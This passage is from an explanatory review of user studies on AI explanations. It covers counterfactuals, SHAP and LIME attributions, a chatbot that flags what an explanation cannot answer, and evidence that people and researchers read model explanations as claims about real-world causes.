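Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and provides one that can. They tested it with 316 people, who saw either feature attributions or curves showing how a score changes as one feature varies. Some had only the explanation and a brief description of it, some used a version of the chatbot that explained the limits but provided no other explanation, and some used the full version.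 Everyone then took a ten-question test without the chatbot. The right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

People who saw attributions answered 28.7% of those six questions correctly with no chatbot, 49.7% with the limited version and 65.7% with the full version. For the curves, the shares were 16.4%, 34.3% and 60.6%. Users of the full chatbot also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell". Sessions also took longer, averaging about 16 minutes with the full chatbot and 10 without one. The system made mistakes too, choosing a suitable tool for only 83 of the 100 questions that the researchers checked by hand.

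The limited chatbot resembles Tešić and Hahn's note, since it tells people what they cannot conclude but offers no other explanation. The limited chatbot helped, but adding other explanations helped considerably more, which fits Irving and colleagues' reason for including them in their correction. However, Xuan and colleagues did not include counterfactual explanations in the larger study, and the mistakes they corrected were about the AI system rather than the world. All of the chatbot's tools describe either the model or its data, so if Tom's friend asked whether an office plant would raise his pay, the chatbot could explain why the counterfactual does not answer that question, but it could not offer an explanation that does.

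## How the finding was received and what other user studies show

*Patterns* published the experiments as a Perspective and labelled them "Proof-of-Concept", its category for work tested on one domain or problem. Tešić and Hahn hoped others would explore how explanations of AI systems affect the people who receive them.

It is unclear how far later work has drawn on the study. Searches by title and author found no direct replication and no later work that cites it, but they were not exhaustive, so such works may exist. In closely related but separate work, *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) warn that an explanation can lead people to give one feature too much causal weight. They do not cite Tešić and Hahn.

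The evidence for comparison therefore comes from studies that set out to test something else, most often how well people understand a model.

### Predicting an AI system's decisions

Tešić and Hahn cite one user study as a precedent for the claim that counterfactual explanations promote causal interpretations of the features an AI system uses. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) asked 127 people to predict whether an app would judge someone to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Participants saw the person's weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether they had eaten. After each of the first 40 predictions, participants learned the app's decision. One group also got a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of four. Another group read that John was over the limit because he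 drank four units, and a control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

| Group | Correct predictions, all 80 cases | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| "Because" explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted the app's decisions reliably better than the control group (p = .003), but not reliably better than the "because" group (p = .25). It was also more satisfied and more trusting than the "because" group, though not reliably more than people who had read no explanation.

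Warren and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals help people reason about the causal importance of the features in the system's decisions. They inferred this from participants' prediction scores and did not ask participants what causes what. The app also used a standard formula to estimate blood alcohol from factors that do affect it, so anyone who concluded that John should have drunk less would have been right about both the app and the world. The study therefore gives some reason to think that counterfactuals draw attention to features, but it could not have shown the mistake that Tešić and Hahn were looking for.

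Warren and colleagues' study includes the comparison that Tešić and Hahn's design lacked, between a counterfactual and another type of explanation. The small difference in accuracy between the two fits Mandel's view that the two wordings express much the same thought. However, Warren and colleagues chose their sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could easily have missed a small one.

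Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne (2023) made the same comparison in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*. The abstract lists 731 participants across the four experiments, although the group sizes in the article add up to 720. In the first experiment, 177 people rated the helpfulness of 16 explanations and then predicted the decisions in 16 new cases. Half used the alcohol app. The others used an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle, based on features such as "PNEC rating" that meant little to most people. The two apps followed the same logic and differed only in their labels.

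Participants found counterfactual explanations more helpful than "because" explanations (p < .001), by about the same margin for both apps, but the counterfactuals did not help them predict any better (p = .71). Their predictions were right 66% of the time for the alcohol app and 56% for the chemical app, where guessing would give 50%. Dai also studied these two kinds of explanation in *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from the same university, Trinity College Dublin.

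None of these prediction scores contradicts Tešić and Hahn's finding, because how well people predict a model's output doesn't show whether they understand what causes the real outcome. For example, someone can predict a salary model perfectly and still wrongly believe that office plants raise pay.

### Reading too much into an explanation

A study by some of the researchers who later built the Explanation Navigator measured a mistake closer to the one in Tom's case. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They showed 200 people in the UK four explanations of a model that predicts the risk of a disease:

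- a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary
- a counterfactual, such as that a patient would have been predicted low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index of 30
- the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement true or false, but not the other. For the counterfactual explanation, the statement that was impossible to infer was about how important the two listed features had been to the prediction.

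Only 39% of participants recognised that they could not tell this from the counterfactual, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. The rest thought they could. Across the four types, people who made this kind of mistake were more confident in their answers than those who avoided it.

Yet 39% was the best result for any of the four explanations, which is a problem for Tešić and Hahn's suggestion that counterfactuals may be especially misleading. The ranking is uncertain, because each type of explanation had its own statement and some statements may have been more tempting than others. The bar chart's statement, for example, was that a higher body mass index and insulin level would increase the predicted risk. Counterfactuals were also harder to understand. Only 53% of participants judged the answerable statement correctly, compared with 85% for the map.

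All the statements in this study were about the model or its predictions. A participant who correctly answered "cannot infer" might still have concluded that losing weight would prevent the disease, and no question in the study tested for this.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) also argues that people tend to draw conclusions about the world from any kind of explanation, not just counterfactuals, because such conclusions are what they ultimately want. If so, replacing counterfactuals with another format would not solve the problem.

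### Making decisions

In their second experiment, Celar and Byrne asked 173 new participants to imagine that each new case was about themselves, and to choose whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Participants who had read counterfactual explanations made more "accurate" decisions than those who had read "because" explanations (p < .03). A decision counted as accurate if it matched what the app would have decided.

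The details of this result suggest that people who had read counterfactuals were more willing than the "because" group to drive or handle the chemical, whether or not it was safe. When the app would have judged the case safe, the counterfactual group agreed with it about 15 percentage points more often. When the app would have judged it unsafe, they agreed about 8 points less often. Participants had only two options, so this means they chose to go ahead more often in the unsafe cases too. (Both numbers are the midpoints of the reported confidence intervals.) Their overall accuracy was only 3 or 4 points higher, because the loss on unsafe cases partly offset the gain on safe ones.

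Celar and Byrne offer another interpretation, that explanations have a stronger effect when they explicitly mention a bad outcome. A counterfactual about a safe case does this ("would have been over the limit"), and so does a "because" explanation of an unsafe one. Under either interpretation, the result is the nearest parallel in these studies to the higher action ratings that Tešić and Hahn found. It suggests that counterfactual wording could affect what people do even if it adds nothing to their understanding of the model. But the experiment had no group without explanations, and people's willingness to drive doesn't show what they believe causes drunkenness.

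The last two experiments, with 370 people in total, used apps that were wrong about every case. Participants found the explanations less helpful, and their answers matched the app's less often, when they knew the subject than when they didn't. This was true both when they predicted the app's decisions and when they made their own. Knowing a subject seems to help people resist bad explanations. This fits Tešić and Hahn's prediction that their effect would be at least as large in unfamiliar domains, although agreeing with an app about a chemical is not the same as forming a causal belief.

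In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked participants separate questions about the world and about the model. They recruited 236 people to estimate house prices in the Netherlands with help from an AI system. Each group saw either no explanation, feature attributions from SHAP, an ordinary counterfactual with one value for each feature, or a counterfactual that gave a range of values.

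In the first 20 trials, participants saw the system's prediction and the explanation, and estimated the true price. Only the group with ranges did reliably better than the group with no explanation. The group with ordinary counterfactuals also did better, but not significantly (p = .08), and the three types of explanation did not differ reliably. In the next 20 trials, participants saw only the house's features and estimated both its true price and the system's prediction. The groups did not differ reliably on either estimate, so any benefit from the explanations did not carry over to houses judged without them.

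This may be compatible with Tešić and Hahn's finding that reading an explanation once changed people's views about the world. Estimating the price of an existing house requires only correlations, so it is closer to their expectation rating, which explanations did not reliably change either. Participants in the housing study also learned the true price after every trial in these two parts, so they could correct a false impression, whereas Tom's advisers in Tešić and Hahn's study were not told what happened to people who bought a plant.

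### A field experiment with job counsellors

The participants in these online studies had little at stake. Wan and colleagues ran their experiment in a public employment service in the European Union between October 2019 and June 2020. When someone registered as unemployed, a counsellor had to assess their risk of staying unemployed for a year or more. A model rated the risk as low, medium or high, and the counsellor could keep or change the rating. In three job centres, 79 counsellors also saw the six most relevant features according to SHAP. In three others, 77 counsellors saw only the rating and its numerical score. The researchers later checked who had remained unemployed.

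Wan and colleagues first looked for a feature on which the counsellors and the model disagreed, and found college education. The model associated it with higher risk, but counsellors who saw no explanations tended to lower the rating for college graduates, which suggests that they believed the opposite. In the 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high risk, explanations that did not mention college education reduced the accuracy of the counsellors' final assessments by 3.5 percentage points. Explanations that mentioned it reduced accuracy by a further 10.4 points, and most of this additional loss came from cases where counsellors overruled the model.

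Wan and colleagues argue that the explanation drew attention to the disputed feature and away from everything else about the candidate. They call this causal overattribution, but they measured accuracy and confidence, not causal beliefs. They even inferred the counsellors' original view of college education from the ratings the counsellors changed. The statistics also warrant some caution because the researchers randomised only six job centres and describe no adjustment for similarity between decisions from the same centre or counsellor.

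The result supports Tešić and Hahn's finding that an accurate statement about a model can make people's judgments worse. But the counsellors seem to have erred mostly by going against the model, whereas Tom's advisers moved towards what the explanation suggested. One likely reason for the difference is that none of Tešić and Hahn's explanations contradicted a firm belief. They suggested that a degree would help, which participants already thought, and that a plant would help, which few people have strong views about. If an explanation had said that Tom's predicted salary would have been higher *without* a degree, participants might have resisted it in the way Wan and colleagues describe.

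### The same mistake among researchers

Researchers who publish with these tools should know more than lay people or job counsellors about how a predictive model works, but Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, found that many make a similar mistake. They reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME (which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the cases around it). In 42.5% of the papers, the researchers treated the output as evidence about the real outcome and not just about the model's predictions. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the other 125.

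Wang and colleagues give typical examples of the wording. One is that a positive SHAP value shows a variable "has a facilitative effect" on the outcome. Another is a recommendation to choose features with positive average SHAP values because those features have positive effects, which is the same reasoning as advising Tom to buy a plant.

The 42.5% also includes papers that claimed only an association, such as that customers with high values of certain features are more likely to leave, so it is not the share that confused correlation with causation. In Tešić and Hahn's terms, such a claim is an expectation, not a recommendation to act. But Wang and colleagues show that even these weaker claims can be unreliable. They simulated 81 datasets in which they knew the true effect of every feature, trained an accurate model on each, and compared the explanations with the true effects. The explanations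 often looked reasonable on average, but some were badly wrong even when the model predicted well. The main reason was correlation between features, which allows equally accurate models to rely on different features. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers may use SHAP and LIME to suggest hypotheses, but should test those hypotheses by other means.

The review has no comparison group, so it can't show that the explanations caused the researchers' conclusions. Some researchers may have already believed in the effects and used SHAP to support that belief. The review does suggest that knowing about machine learning is not enough to prevent the mistake. It also shows that the mistake occurs outside experiments, and with feature attributions as well as counterfactuals.

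Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) draw a more radical conclusion in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by nearly 50 researchers. They argue that the field rests on conceptual confusions and false assumptions. They put "explanation" in quotation marks throughout, partly because in XAI it generally refers to "how a model works, not how the world works". They define a scientific explanation as one that connects a prediction to causal relationships, knowledge of the subject or experimental evidence. They would keep technical analysis of models for specialists, but would not claim that it explains real-world phenomena. They would replace after-the-fact explanations for users with expert checks of a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes.

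This goes much further than Tešić and Hahn, who would keep the explanation and add a note. It would remove the sentence about the office plant, which is one source of the false belief. However, an expert check of the salary model would mainly show how often its predictions are right. In Experiment 2, a prediction alone raised action ratings, and certifying the model as accurate might raise them further.
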